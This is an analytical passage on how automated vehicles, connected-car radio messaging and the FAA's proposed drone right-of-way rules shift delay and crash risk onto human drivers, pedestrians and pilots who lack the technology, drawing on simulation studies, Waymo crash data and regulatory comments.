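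At one of the junctions, on State Street, the average delay was 42.6 seconds with no automated cars, 34.2 seconds when half the cars were automated, and 15.3 seconds when 90% were. If human drivers wait at least as long as automated cars, their average delay at 50% automation must be between 34.2 seconds and 68.4 seconds, the upper limit being the case where automated cars never wait. Human drivers might therefore have waited anywhere from 8 seconds less to 26 seconds more than they did with no automated cars. At 90% automation, their average delay could be anywhere from 15 to 153 seconds.

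When automated vehicles replaced the last 10% of human drivers, the average delay fell to 0.9 seconds. Replacing that final tenth saved more time per vehicle than replacing the first half, so a city that looked only at the average would have a strong reason to get human drivers off the road. But signals that adapted to traffic and detected waiting cars cut the average from 42.6 seconds to 30.0 with no automated vehicles, a larger saving than automating half the fleet.

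Parks-Young and Sharon also varied which turns each class of vehicle could make from each lane. At the junction of 5600 West and 3500 South, tighter rules for human drivers made average delay much worse when all drivers were human. When 60% of cars were automated, the same rules cut average delay from 34.2 to 30.7 seconds. Minimising average delay can therefore mean restricting human drivers once enough cars are automated, whatever the effect on those drivers' own waiting time.

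However, letting automated cars turn from more lanes could increase delays. At the junction of 900 East and 5600 South, with 20% of cars automated, the average delay was at least 109 seconds under this change, compared with at least 56 under the existing rules. Both figures are minimums because the queues grew so long that the simulator could not add new cars on time. A likely cause of the longer delay is that cars waiting to turn blocked the lane for everyone behind them.

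### A lane for automated cars

Human drivers' delay is easier to isolate in *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow* (Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues, 2025), which proposes different rules for human and automated drivers on the same road. The paper assumes that automated cars drive no better than competent humans, so any advantage the automated cars had in the simulation came from the rules.

The simulated road has two lanes that merge into one. For the last 500 metres before the merge, the left lane is open only to buses and to automated cars carrying a minimum number of people. Once a minute, the system checks the lane's speed, raising the minimum by one if traffic is slower than a target speed and lowering it if traffic is faster. For comparison, existing law reserves the lane for buses. The traffic follows the daily pattern on a Tel Aviv motorway, scaled to three levels.

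The table gives the average time lost on the road, in seconds, at the lightest and middle levels of traffic.

| Share automated | Human, light traffic | Automated with one occupant, light traffic | Human, middle traffic | Automated with one occupant, middle traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 143 | – | 193 | – |
| 10% | 58 | 39 | 182 | 132 |
| 30% | 107 | 83 | 204 | 160 |
| 50% | 121 | 105 | 212 | 185 |
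| 90% | 137 | 132 | 220 | 211 |

In light traffic, human drivers gain at every level, but the gain shrinks as the level rises. In the middle case, they gain at 10% but are worse off than under the bus lane by the time the level reaches 30%. In the heaviest traffic, they start to lose at about 50%.

Those losses leave out the time cars spend queuing to get onto the road, which falls equally on every kind of vehicle. Including it, average delay per passenger in the middle case drops from 5,238 seconds (87 minutes) to 3,934 when 30% of cars are automated. Human drivers almost certainly share in that reduction, which is far larger than the 11 seconds they lose on the road itself. But an average delay of 87 minutes on one kilometre of road means the simulated traffic far exceeded the road's capacity, so the size of the gain is not a forecast.

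On a more realistic road, where five lanes narrow to three, the improvement over the bus lane was 11% when 10% of cars were automated and 2% when 90% were. When Kraicer and colleagues added the next junction, none of the policies worked well, and opening the lane to everybody gave the best result.

The lane can work without excluding human drivers. In the main simulation, a rule that admitted any car carrying at least three people, human-driven or not, performed about as well with no automated cars as the new law did with 10%. Kraicer and colleagues set that rule aside because human drivers can break it with little risk of being caught. Their case for excluding human drivers therefore depends on the difficulty of enforcement, and it would no longer hold if a camera could reliably count passengers.

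### Putting fairness into the signals

Another approach is to include fairness between vehicle classes among a traffic signal's objectives. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, trained a controller by trial and error on a simulated four-way junction with 12 lanes. It sets the length of green lights and can designate lanes for automated cars, human drivers or both. Its training penalised delay, safety violations and unfairness, which they define as the difference between the two classes' average waits divided by the longer wait. If humans wait 60 seconds and automated cars 40, the penalty is a third. The controller could lower that penalty by delaying automated cars without shortening human drivers' waits.

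Human drivers waited 1.59 times as long as automated cars. The paper's abstract presents this as an improvement, but in its results section the ratio is 11.2% higher than under a rival learning controller. Human drivers waited 6.9% less than under that controller, but the ratio rose because automated cars waited 15.9% less.

These numbers are questionable because the paper also reports an overall average delay 51.7% below the rival's, which does not fit with reductions of 6.9% and 15.9% for the two classes in the same traffic. The fairness formula is a more useful contribution than the results.

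### How considerate cars can slow everyone down

Automated cars can also affect delay through the routes they take. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) models a road network where each human takes the fastest route available, while automated cars choose routes to reduce everyone's total travel time. In this model, adding these automated cars can increase total travel time.

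In an invented example, six thousand cars travel from S to T through either A or B. A shortcut runs from A to B, and a slow road runs directly from S to T.

| Road | Minutes, with x thousand cars on it |
|---|---|
| S to A, and B to T | 10x |
| A to T, and S to B | 50 + x |
| A to B (shortcut) | 10 + x |
| S to T (direct) | 120 + x |

With only human drivers, 2,000 go through A, 2,000 go through B, and 2,000 take the shortcut, using both A and B. Nobody takes the direct road. Every trip takes 92 minutes, for a total of 552,000 minutes.

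Now suppose that 10% of the cars are automated. A trip through A takes 92 minutes and adds 42 minutes to other people's journeys, for a total of 134 minutes. The total for the empty direct road is only 120 minutes, so all 600 automated cars take it.

Human drivers then respond to the space this leaves, and the number using the shortcut rises from 2,000 to about 2,400. Each of those cars uses both of the roads that congest most easily. Human trips get only slightly faster, at 90.6 minutes, while automated cars take 120.6 minutes. Total travel time rises to about 561,000 minutes.

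Yi and Wei prove a condition for this to happen when the automated share is small. Each diverted car must lose more time than it saves the human drivers after they have changed their routes. In the example, each of the first cars to divert loses 28 minutes and saves the others a total of about 14 minutes, rather than the 42 it would have saved them if nobody had switched. The proof also requires that travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, that the routes in use are mathematically independent (it is enough for each to include a road that no other route uses), and that humans avoid the automated cars' preferred route because it is slower.

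However, considerate cars make no difference to total travel time if every route takes the same time when empty, and they never increase it if the network is a chain of parallel roads.

In this example, the automated cars' passengers each lose almost 29 minutes, while human drivers save about a minute and a half. Human delay can therefore fall while total delay rises. The reverse happened with the one-lane traffic lights, which reduced average delay but increased delay for human drivers.

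### Delay as a reason to switch

Some designers see the longer delay for human drivers as an advantage. Dresner and Stone point out that new transport systems often fail because nobody gains by being first to use them. For example, public transport would be cheaper and faster if everyone took it, but that gives no single driver a reason to leave the car at home. A junction that lets automated cars through sooner rewards their owners from the start. Encouraging people to switch is likewise one of the two aims of Kraicer and colleagues' law.

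The argument is strongest where the reward doesn't delay human drivers, as in Dresner and Stone's test with equal numbers of human-driven and automated vehicles. They conclude that nobody would have a reason to oppose such a system. Under the one-lane pattern in light traffic, however, the incentive penalizes human drivers, who wait longer than they did before any vehicles were automated.

A penalty can only change the behaviour of people who can respond to it. Dresner and Stone mention people who enjoy driving, including the owner of a "classic" car. But someone may also drive an old car because they can't afford another, or need a van that no manufacturer sells in an automated version. A cyclist could only switch by giving up cycling. For these people, the extra delay is only a burden. They are also likely to make up a growing share of the remaining human drivers, since those who can easily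 switch will tend to do so first. The incentive would therefore be losing its effect by the time the one-lane pattern was introduced.

Even for people who could switch to an automated car, the incentive may fade as more cars become automated. In Kraicer and colleagues' middle traffic case, a person travelling alone saves 50 seconds by using an automated car when 10% of cars are automated, but only about 10 seconds when 90% are. The benefit grows for people who share a car.

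*Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles* argues that automated cars should get no advantage at these junctions and that human drivers should share the benefits equally. Otherwise, it says, the public might turn against automated vehicles, and human drivers mind stopping more than passengers do. Some people can't switch to automated cars, which is a further reason to protect human drivers from delay, but it doesn't require equal waits. A city could promise that no human driver will wait longer than at ordinary lights, and still let automated cars through sooner.

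## Crash risk for people without a connection

Crash studies are more directly relevant to exclusion than delay studies. But most still rely on simulators, and the largest body of real crash data comes from driverless cars that use their own sensors rather than messages from other road users.

### What a car broadcasts

The European braking warning goes out only when a car brakes hard, whereas its American counterpart, the basic safety message, goes out continuously. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the message gives the car's heading, speed and location, and the car broadcasts an update up to ten times a second. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) also lists brake status among the contents.

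The receiving car compares the sender's path with its own. If two cars are each 45 metres from a blind crossing and travelling at 54 km/h, both will reach it in three seconds, and a message can alert each driver before they can see each other. Unlike a camera, the radio doesn't need a clear view, so it works round corners and in poor weather. Its range depends on the equipment and the surroundings, and is up to 800 metres in Volkswagen's system.

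As with the braking warning, both cars need the radio, because a receiver can't detect a car that doesn't transmit. The U.S. Department of Transportation once published an estimate that messages between vehicles and with roadside equipment could prevent or reduce the severity of up to 80% of crashes not involving impaired drivers. If that upper limit applied to crashes between two cars, and a tenth of cars had the radio, the messages could affect only 0.8% of those crashes. Trailer/Body Builders reported that the regulator expected it would take many years to equip enough cars without a legal requirement, if it ever happened. The regulator withdrew its proposed requirement in 2023.

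### Reporting people who send nothing

Collective perception can help protect people who don't have a radio, because connected cars report what their sensors detect as well as their own positions. A car might report a pedestrian between two parked vans, with estimates of the person's position and speed and of how reliable the detection is. Another connected car whose view the vans block can then slow down in time. The pedestrian may never know about the exchange. The Federal Register notice lists "extended sensors", the radio industry's term for sharing sensor data, among the advances that newer 5G equipment might allow.

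Suppose five cars near a crossing can see a pedestrian whom an approaching driver cannot. If 10% of cars are connected and all of those have good sensors, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five can report the pedestrian. The approaching car has only a 10% chance of being connected, so the report helps in about 4% of such cases. If half of cars are connected, it helps in about 48%. Basic safety messages alone would not help even if every car were connected, because the pedestrian doesn't transmit.

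In the model of chance meetings, collective perception raises c, the fraction of the machines' protection that carries over to humans. It doesn't help when the approaching car has no radio. It also spreads mistakes, since a car that wrongly reports a pedestrian can make several others brake unnecessarily. Longer messages take up more of the radio band, so cars may have to limit which objects they report. A good rule would give priority to people who send no messages, because connected cars already transmit their presence.

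### Counting near misses

Crashes are rare, and simulated drivers usually follow rules that keep them apart, so researchers count near misses instead. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026), a simulation of an attack on the radio channel, uses two common measures.

Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car that is 12 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. The study records a conflict when this falls below 1.5 seconds and the closing speed is above 2 metres per second. For crossing traffic, it records a conflict when the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a three-metre square and another entering it, is under two seconds. The study then divides the rear-end count by the total time that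 vehicles spent in the area, so that heavier traffic alone doesn't make a run look more dangerous.

Both measures can mislead when some of the cars are connected. Two cars travelling nine metres apart at exactly the same speed have no time-to-collision value because the gap isn't closing, yet a human driving the second car would probably hit the first if it braked hard. Two automated cars that have agreed to cross a junction one second apart count as a conflict even if the manoeuvre is safe. Near misses between connected cars should therefore be counted separately from those involving humans, though equal counts may still not mean that the two groups face equal danger.

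Sekar and Nezamoddini report a single total of safety violations for their simulated junction. It was 9.3% below the baseline when 20% of vehicles were connected and automated, and 13.0% below at 40%, the largest reduction at any share.

We can partly work out who benefited by assuming that each violation involves two cars that met at random. At 20% penetration, 4% of meetings are between two connected cars. Eliminating every violation in those meetings would reduce the total by only 4%, so more than half of the improvement must have come from meetings that involved a human driver. At 40% penetration, 16% of meetings are between connected cars, which could account for the whole improvement. Violations involving human drivers could have fallen, stayed the same or risen by as much as 3.6%. Even the totals may be unreliable, because the paper's delay figures are inconsistent.

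### Copying the gaps in a platoon

Automated vehicles can also endanger human drivers by changing the drivers' habits. In a platoon, vehicles exchange radio messages to follow one another closely. They might keep a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is nine metres at 108 km/h. A human driver might cover 45 metres at that speed before braking, but a vehicle can manage the shorter gap if it receives the braking signal almost at once.

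In *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013) asked 42 people to follow a car in a driving simulator. On some drives, a platoon travelled in the next lane with gaps of 1.0 or 0.3 seconds between its vehicles. After each drive, the researchers measured the range of gaps each person felt safe with. Beside the tighter platoon, drivers' shortest gaps came very close to the bottom of that range but didn't go below it.

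*Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014) describes a second experiment, with 30 people, that compared gaps of 0.3 and 1.4 seconds between platoon vehicles. Beside the tighter platoon, people left shorter gaps on average and spent more time less than a second behind the car in front, which the researchers treated as unsafe. The effect did not carry over from one drive to the next. These drivers took on extra risk because of a communication channel they were not part of. This is some of the most direct evidence of harm shifting to people without a connection, although neither experiment measured crashes.

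Later studies, reviewed in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026), are less consistent. In a simulator experiment by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, the automated vehicles left shorter gaps than human drivers. Drivers' median gap fell from 2.09 seconds in all-human traffic to 1.70 when half of the other vehicles were automated and 1.35 when all of them were. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi used automated vehicles that generally left longer gaps, and human drivers increased theirs from 3 seconds to 3.5 on the main highway. But near the on-ramps they cut their gaps from 2.3 seconds to 1.3, possibly because traffic there was heavier. If people do copy the gaps they see, carmakers could improve human driving by programming automated vehicles to leave larger ones.

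A shorter gap doesn't always raise the risk of a crash. Wen, Cui and Jian found that human drivers on real roads kept a gap of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind other human drivers. But Mahdinia and colleagues found in a field test that people's speed varied about 19% less when the car ahead drove like an automated one. The steadier driving could offset the slightly shorter gap and leave the risk about the same.

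Reddy and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 47 drivers, varying whether the car ahead looked automated and whether it drove like an automated car. They conclude that people leave smaller gaps behind automated cars. But in a simpler comparison of the median driver in each condition, they found no robust difference, so the effect is probably small. The experiment also tested how people follow a single car, not how they drive beside a tight platoon.

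Platoons pose a more immediate problem when a human driver needs to change lanes through one. *How does a human interact with platooning automated vehicles?*, an article in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, reports a crash rate of 59% when human drivers moved into a platoon with 0.8-second gaps, and 39% with 1.0-second gaps. Even with 1.4-second gaps, more than one attempt in ten ended in a crash. At 108 km/h, a 0.8-second gap is 24 metres, so a typical car in the middle of it has less than 10 metres in front and behind.

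Those rates would not apply to ordinary roads, where many drivers would wait for a better opportunity. But a driver at the end of a slip road may not be able to wait. *Safety and experience of other drivers while interacting with automated vehicle platoons* (2021) reports a simulator study of 16 drivers joining a motorway. Participants found the manoeuvre unsafe and mentally demanding, and they commonly expected the platoon to adjust for them. A platoon that opens a gap when its sensors detect a merging car would meet that expectation without any message to the driver.

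### Automated steering and giving way

Drivers without a connection depend on other people's courtesy as well as their skill. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested whether safety technology weakens that courtesy. They recruited 300 people online and paired them up, and each person drove a small robot car by remote control. The two cars approached each other on a single-lane road. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and players earned more the sooner they arrived.

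Each pair played ten rounds, so the partners could take turns giving way. Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once before a collision. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver hadn't.

Automatic steering removes a selfish player's reason to give way. Suppose a clear run earns 10 points, swerving loses 3 of them, and a crash leaves both players with nothing. Without automatic steering, going straight earns 10 if the other player swerves and nothing if they don't. With it, going straight earns 10 or 7, while swerving voluntarily earns 7 whatever the other player does.

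In the ordinary cars, one player gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. With automatic steering, this fell to 4.7%, and nobody took turns. Collisions also fell, and players reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average. With automatic braking, one player gave way in 48.6% of rounds, though the braking didn't clearly reduce collisions.

The change also persisted after automatic steering was removed. In a supplementary test, pairs who had used it for five rounds and then drove without it didn't start giving way significantly more often. In a follow-up with 240 people, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. It found that driving in a real setting made people more cooperative, but that automatic steering outweighed this effect.

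These experiments did not involve a machine-only channel, and both players in a pair always had the same equipment, so the results can't show how an assisted driver would treat an unassisted one. The unassisted driver might have to swerve for a car that keeps coming, or might learn that the other car always swerves and take advantage of it. The lesson that applies to exclusion is that fewer crashes among people with a technology do not guarantee better treatment for everyone else.

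### Driverless cars that don't depend on messages

The strongest evidence against the need for a safety channel comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its cars drive using their own cameras, radar and laser sensors. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

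| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These are the company's own figures, but other work supports them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, used the same approach. Waymo reports that the paper found reductions of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% in those that injured cyclists. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives the results of the institute's own comparison over about 50 million miles. It reports reductions of 68% in all crashes that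 a person would normally report to the police and 81% in injury crashes, but doesn't give separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists.

The figures for human drivers include an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 rather than 93, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% lower. The rear-end result is less secure, because the reduction would shrink from 48% to about 23%.

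Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, to be consistent with police data on human drivers, which leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But if one of its cars braked suddenly and two human drivers behind it collided with each other, the crash would not appear in the comparison. Carmakers have the least incentive to fix harm that their cars shift onto other people in this way, and these figures can't show how common it is.

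Even so, these results suggest that most of the protection pedestrians could gain from a driverless car doesn't require exchanging messages with it. If messages had prevented all seven of the remaining pedestrian crashes, they would have added less than eight percentage points to a reduction of about 93%. Pedestrians needed no equipment to benefit, but they benefited only when the approaching car was a Waymo. If such cars drove 1% of the miles in a city, pedestrians' overall risk would therefore fall by about 1%.

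Messages can help more where a human is driving. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain in Waymo's figures. Reddy and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which the most common crash between an automated car and a human-driven one was a human driver hitting a stationary automated car from behind. The explanation given was that the automated car had braked suddenly, for a pedestrian for example, and the driver behind had noticed too late. Better sensors on the automated car can't fully solve this problem, but a warning to the driver behind or gentler braking might.

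### Phone alerts and external displays

Reaching a pedestrian directly is harder than reaching a driver. NHTSA suggested that drivers might one day carry a safety radio as a handheld device or a smartphone function, and a pedestrian could carry one too. The device could broadcast the pedestrian's position to cars or alert the pedestrian to danger.

Broadcasting is the more promising use, because the car can respond even if the pedestrian is distracted. An alert has to get the pedestrian's attention and leave time to react. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second reaches the road from three metres away in about two seconds. Phone location is often wrong by several metres, so the system may not be able to tell whether that person is at the kerb or safely back from it. It would then either give many false alarms or miss real dangers. Both uses leave out people without a working phone, but collective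 perception could still cover them.

People can see lights or displays on the outside of a car without needing a device. The experiment by Shirado and colleagues gives indirect evidence on whether these signals help. Half of the pairs of players could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you", which a player could see only when facing the sender's car. In ordinary cars, messages raised the share of rounds in which players took turns from 5.3% to 24.7%. Messages had no such effect in cars with automatic steering, partly because players sent fewer of them and often drove past before receiving them. A display may also fail to help if the car doesn't slow down.

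A display can also mislead. A pedestrian who reads "go ahead" on one car may step in front of another in the next lane, because the message applies only to the first car. Even a light that only identifies a car as automated can change how people drive. In a field test by Zhao and colleagues, which Reddy and colleagues review, people who trusted automated cars followed one more closely when they could recognise it, while sceptics kept further back. When they couldn't recognise it, there was no difference. Brake lights and hazard lights have an advantage here because drivers already know what they mean, though a blind pedestrian would need a sound.

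### A junction that adapts to human drivers

A junction can be designed around the signals people already use, so they don't have to learn new ones. Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018) designed one in *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* and proved that it prevents collisions under stated conditions. Human drivers follow traffic lights, which keep their usual meaning, while automated cars request permission by radio to cross. Roadside sensors track the human-driven cars, so those cars need no equipment.

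The design assumes that humans may change speed at any moment, react more slowly than automated cars and brake less hard. It calculates the distance a human driver needs to stop from three parts:

stopping distance = v²/(2a) + v_max T + s.

Here v is the car's speed, a is how hard a human can brake, v_max is the speed limit, T is the driver's reaction time, and s is a margin for the size of the vehicle. With invented values of 15 metres per second for both speeds, braking of 5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 metres, the distance is 22.5 + 22.5 + 5 = 50 metres.

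If the light turns amber when a driver is 40 metres away, that driver can't stop in time. The junction holds the light at amber until the car has entered. It also treats every human driver who may be too close to stop as though they will cross, and refuses entry to any automated car whose path would conflict with theirs. This caution can reduce the number of vehicles the junction handles, which Liu and colleagues accept for the sake of safety.

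To address rear-end crashes, the design also requires that an automated car with a human driver behind it never brake harder than a human can. The automated car therefore has to leave more room in front. If it could brake at 8 metres per second squared but limits itself to 5, it needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second instead of about 14. Because the automated car makes this adjustment, the human driver doesn't need to know what kind of car is ahead.

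Some designs with a safety guarantee place no special limit on the automated car's braking when a human is close behind. One example is the controller that Tzortzoglou and Beaver (2025) propose in *Mixed Traffic*. It uses radio only to learn the timing of traffic lights and detects other vehicles with the car's own sensors, which suits mixed traffic well because other drivers need no radio. But its rear-end guarantee covers only collisions with the vehicle in front.

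The proof by Liu and colleagues depends on human drivers obeying the lights and keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. They argue that this is reasonable because no junction could be safe otherwise, even with only human drivers. Yet Gouy found in experiments that people followed the car ahead more closely when driving beside a tight platoon. The proof also covers only vehicles. For it to cover pedestrians, the roadside sensors would have to detect them, and the lights would have to stay red for traffic until the slowest had crossed.

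## Having to be electronically visible: crewed aircraft and drones

Liu, Hsieh and Kumar's junction accommodates drivers who have no equipment. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed in August 2025 that drones flying beyond their operators' sight in low-altitude airspace would generally have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

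### Who can detect whom

Pilots in clear weather avoid each other largely by looking out of the window, a practice called see-and-avoid. This works badly for small drones. A 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. It estimated their chance of spotting a small drone at far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those many hobbyists fly. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites the study in its comments opposing parts of the proposal.

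US rules keep most drones within sight of their operators, who must watch for other aircraft and give way to all of them. Anyone who wants to fly farther needs a waiver and must show the FAA how the drone will avoid traffic. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most of the waivers rely on a radio system called ADS-B.

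An aircraft with ADS-B Out gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it, along with its altitude and speed, at least once a second. Radar updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds, and a plane at 100 knots travels about 260 to 620 metres in that time. A drone can carry the receiver, called ADS-B In, or its operator can keep it on the ground. One drone company told GAO that its drones can detect a transmitting aircraft a few miles away. If the drone and the aircraft are four kilometres apart and closing at 80 metres per second, the drone has 50 seconds to get out of the way.

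The system detects only aircraft that transmit. US rules require ADS-B Out around the busiest airports and at higher altitudes, but not in most of the low airspace where drones fly. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Crop dusters and some helicopters never enter airspace that requires one. Police and military crews may sometimes switch their transmitters off.

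Detect-and-avoid sensors can also find aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Cameras can look in every direction, but they have trouble telling aircraft from birds. Microphones can identify particular propellers by their sound, but they also pick up wind and motorway traffic. Ground radar works at night, but its range can be short and it is hard to move. Groups representing general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, told GAO that the safest drone would combine ADS-B In with one of these sensors. A drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision more dangerous.

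| Method | Drone detects a transmitting aircraft | Drone detects a silent aircraft | Pilot detects a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot looking out | – | – | Rarely, if the drone is small |
| ADS-B | Yes | No | No |
| Cameras, microphones or ground radar used by the drone operator | If in range | If in range | No |

Pilots can't use ADS-B to find drones because the FAA generally bars drones from transmitting on it, though drones may still receive ADS-B signals. When the ban took effect in 2021, the FAA said that so many drones could saturate the frequencies and blind receivers on the ground, according to a quotation on the website of Rupprecht Law, a law firm. The worry is reasonable, since the FAA expected more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, while AOPA counts a little over 200,000 registered general aviation aircraft.

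Drones broadcast a signal called Remote ID over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but its purpose is to help police identify them. GAO describes a study in which some Remote ID beacons had enough range for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others that also met the FAA's standard had only a fraction of that range.

Under the new proposal, drones would keep clear of one another through a separate traffic management service. An analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, reported by General Aviation News (2025), calls this "strictly a drone-to-drone service" and says it doesn't currently work with air traffic control technology. Pilots would have no part in the exchange. A pilot with a transmitter can still benefit because drones can receive its signal and avoid the aircraft, but the pilot may never learn that a drone was nearby.

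### The August 2025 proposal

The proposal is known as Part 108, after its place in the federal regulations. It would replace most waivers with standing rules for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety among the uses it would allow. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".)

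According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a follow-up notice, these drones would have right of way over a crewed aircraft except when that aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
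- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

By transmitting, pilots would therefore keep right of way everywhere instead of only in certain places. AOPA adds that drones would have complete right of way in "shielded areas", the airspace close to structures such as power lines.

A separate requirement would make drones detect and avoid aircraft that send no signal, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, drones could rely on the other aircraft's signal. These boundaries don't quite match the right-of-way exceptions, so a plane that sends no signal would have right of way when landing at a country airfield, even over a drone that might be unable to detect it. AOPA points out that many of the busiest general aviation airports lie outside Class B and C.

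The idea of tying right of way to equipment came from an advisory committee's 2022 report. The FAA told GAO that the committee's version didn't account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or police and military crews flying with it switched off, that might be unable to give way. The FAA's own proposal still kept the principle, but added exceptions for particular places. AOPA, which sat on the committee, says the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone side and often dismissed what pilots' groups told them.

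The FAA had also considered requiring ADS-B Out for every crewed aircraft below 500 feet. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* quotes the agency as saying this was "not tenable" because of the cost and burden. Under Part 108, pilots could still choose not to buy a transmitter, but they would then have to give way to drones.

### The dispute over right of way

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. The main disagreement was about what would happen to a pilot without a transmitter, not whether transmitters are useful. AOPA and NBAA, which represents business aviation, both objected on this point, although AOPA supports the development of cheap portable transmitters and NBAA recommended electronic conspicuity for all airspace users.

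Right-of-way rules have long favoured the least manoeuvrable aircraft. AOPA wants to keep that principle, noting that many drones can stop in mid-air or change direction abruptly. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that Vertical Aviation International, a helicopter industry group, argued that aircraft with people on board should have priority over those without. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-duster pilots, warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions would "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

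Commenters who favoured wider use of transmitters said it would make the airspace safer for everyone and help drones fit into it. Some called compulsory transmitters in low airspace the only workable way to prevent collisions. Some commenters objected to making drone operators buy sensors, saying the equipment was prohibitively expensive and its safety value hadn't been proved. But pilots of aircraft that aren't transmitting would have only those sensors to rely on.

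*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, makes a broader complaint that the existing patchwork of waivers has made it hard for the industry to expand. One supporter of the new services, the Northern Plains UAS Test Site, told the FAA that software for keeping drones apart and checking that each one is following its planned route could eventually support crewed flights too. That would benefit pilots, but they would have to wait for it, whereas the change in right of way would apply as soon as the rule took effect.

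AOPA thinks drone operators should pay for sensors because they are the newcomers. It says pilots have had to buy a lot of expensive equipment over the decades and pay fees and taxes into the Aviation Trust Fund, while drone operators have not had to contribute to the fund. A smaller group of commenters agreed that drone operators should bear more of the cost, but the FAA wrote in its notice that this group offered no answer to the practical problems others had raised.

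Equipping crewed aircraft with transmitters might take fewer devices than equipping drone operations with sensors. There are roughly five commercial drones for every registered general aviation aircraft, and one transmitter makes an aircraft visible to every drone with a receiver in range, while a sensor helps only the drone operation that uses it. The comparison is rough, since many aircraft already transmit, many drones will never fly out of sight, and AOPA's count leaves out many small recreational aircraft. It also doesn't settle whether the cheapest solution is fair to the pilots who would have to buy the device.

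The accident record doesn't show how much protection is needed. Officials at the National Transportation Safety Board told GAO that they had investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States since 2006 and attributed five to collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft. But we can infer little from those years about an airspace full of long-distance drones, because most drones had to stay within sight.

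AOPA disputes the assumption that few crewed aircraft fly below 500 feet, citing emergency services, crop spraying, seaplanes and inspections of power lines and other infrastructure. Many of these flights are in the countryside, where the proposal would give the least protection to aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

### Waiting for a cheap transmitter

The proposal's promise to pilots depended on a device that the FAA had not yet defined. The agency said it would set requirements for a low-cost, portable device that works without an onboard electrical system in any crewed aircraft, including balloons. The device's only purpose would be to preserve the pilot's right of way over Part 108 drones.

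The FAA had already written a standard for a simpler transmitter, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, intended for gliders, balloons and other exempt aircraft. GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development costs.

The FAA tested portable ADS-B devices in May and June 2024 and found that where the pilot mounts the device, which way it points and how the aircraft is built all weaken the signal from inside a cockpit. These effects can multiply. In an invented example, a device should reach 10 kilometres, but each factor halves its power in some direction, so only an eighth gets out. Because range in open air is proportional to the square root of power, the device would reach only about 3.5 kilometres in that direction. A working transmitter could therefore give a drone much less warning than its specifications suggest.

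In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on conspicuity and right of way for 14 days. Five months earlier it had proposed making right of way depend on whether an aircraft was transmitting its position, and it was still finding out what pilots without ADS-B Out would be able to buy. It asked whether any suitable devices existed, who made them, how soon they could reach the American market once there was an approved standard, and whether they could alert the user to a failure.

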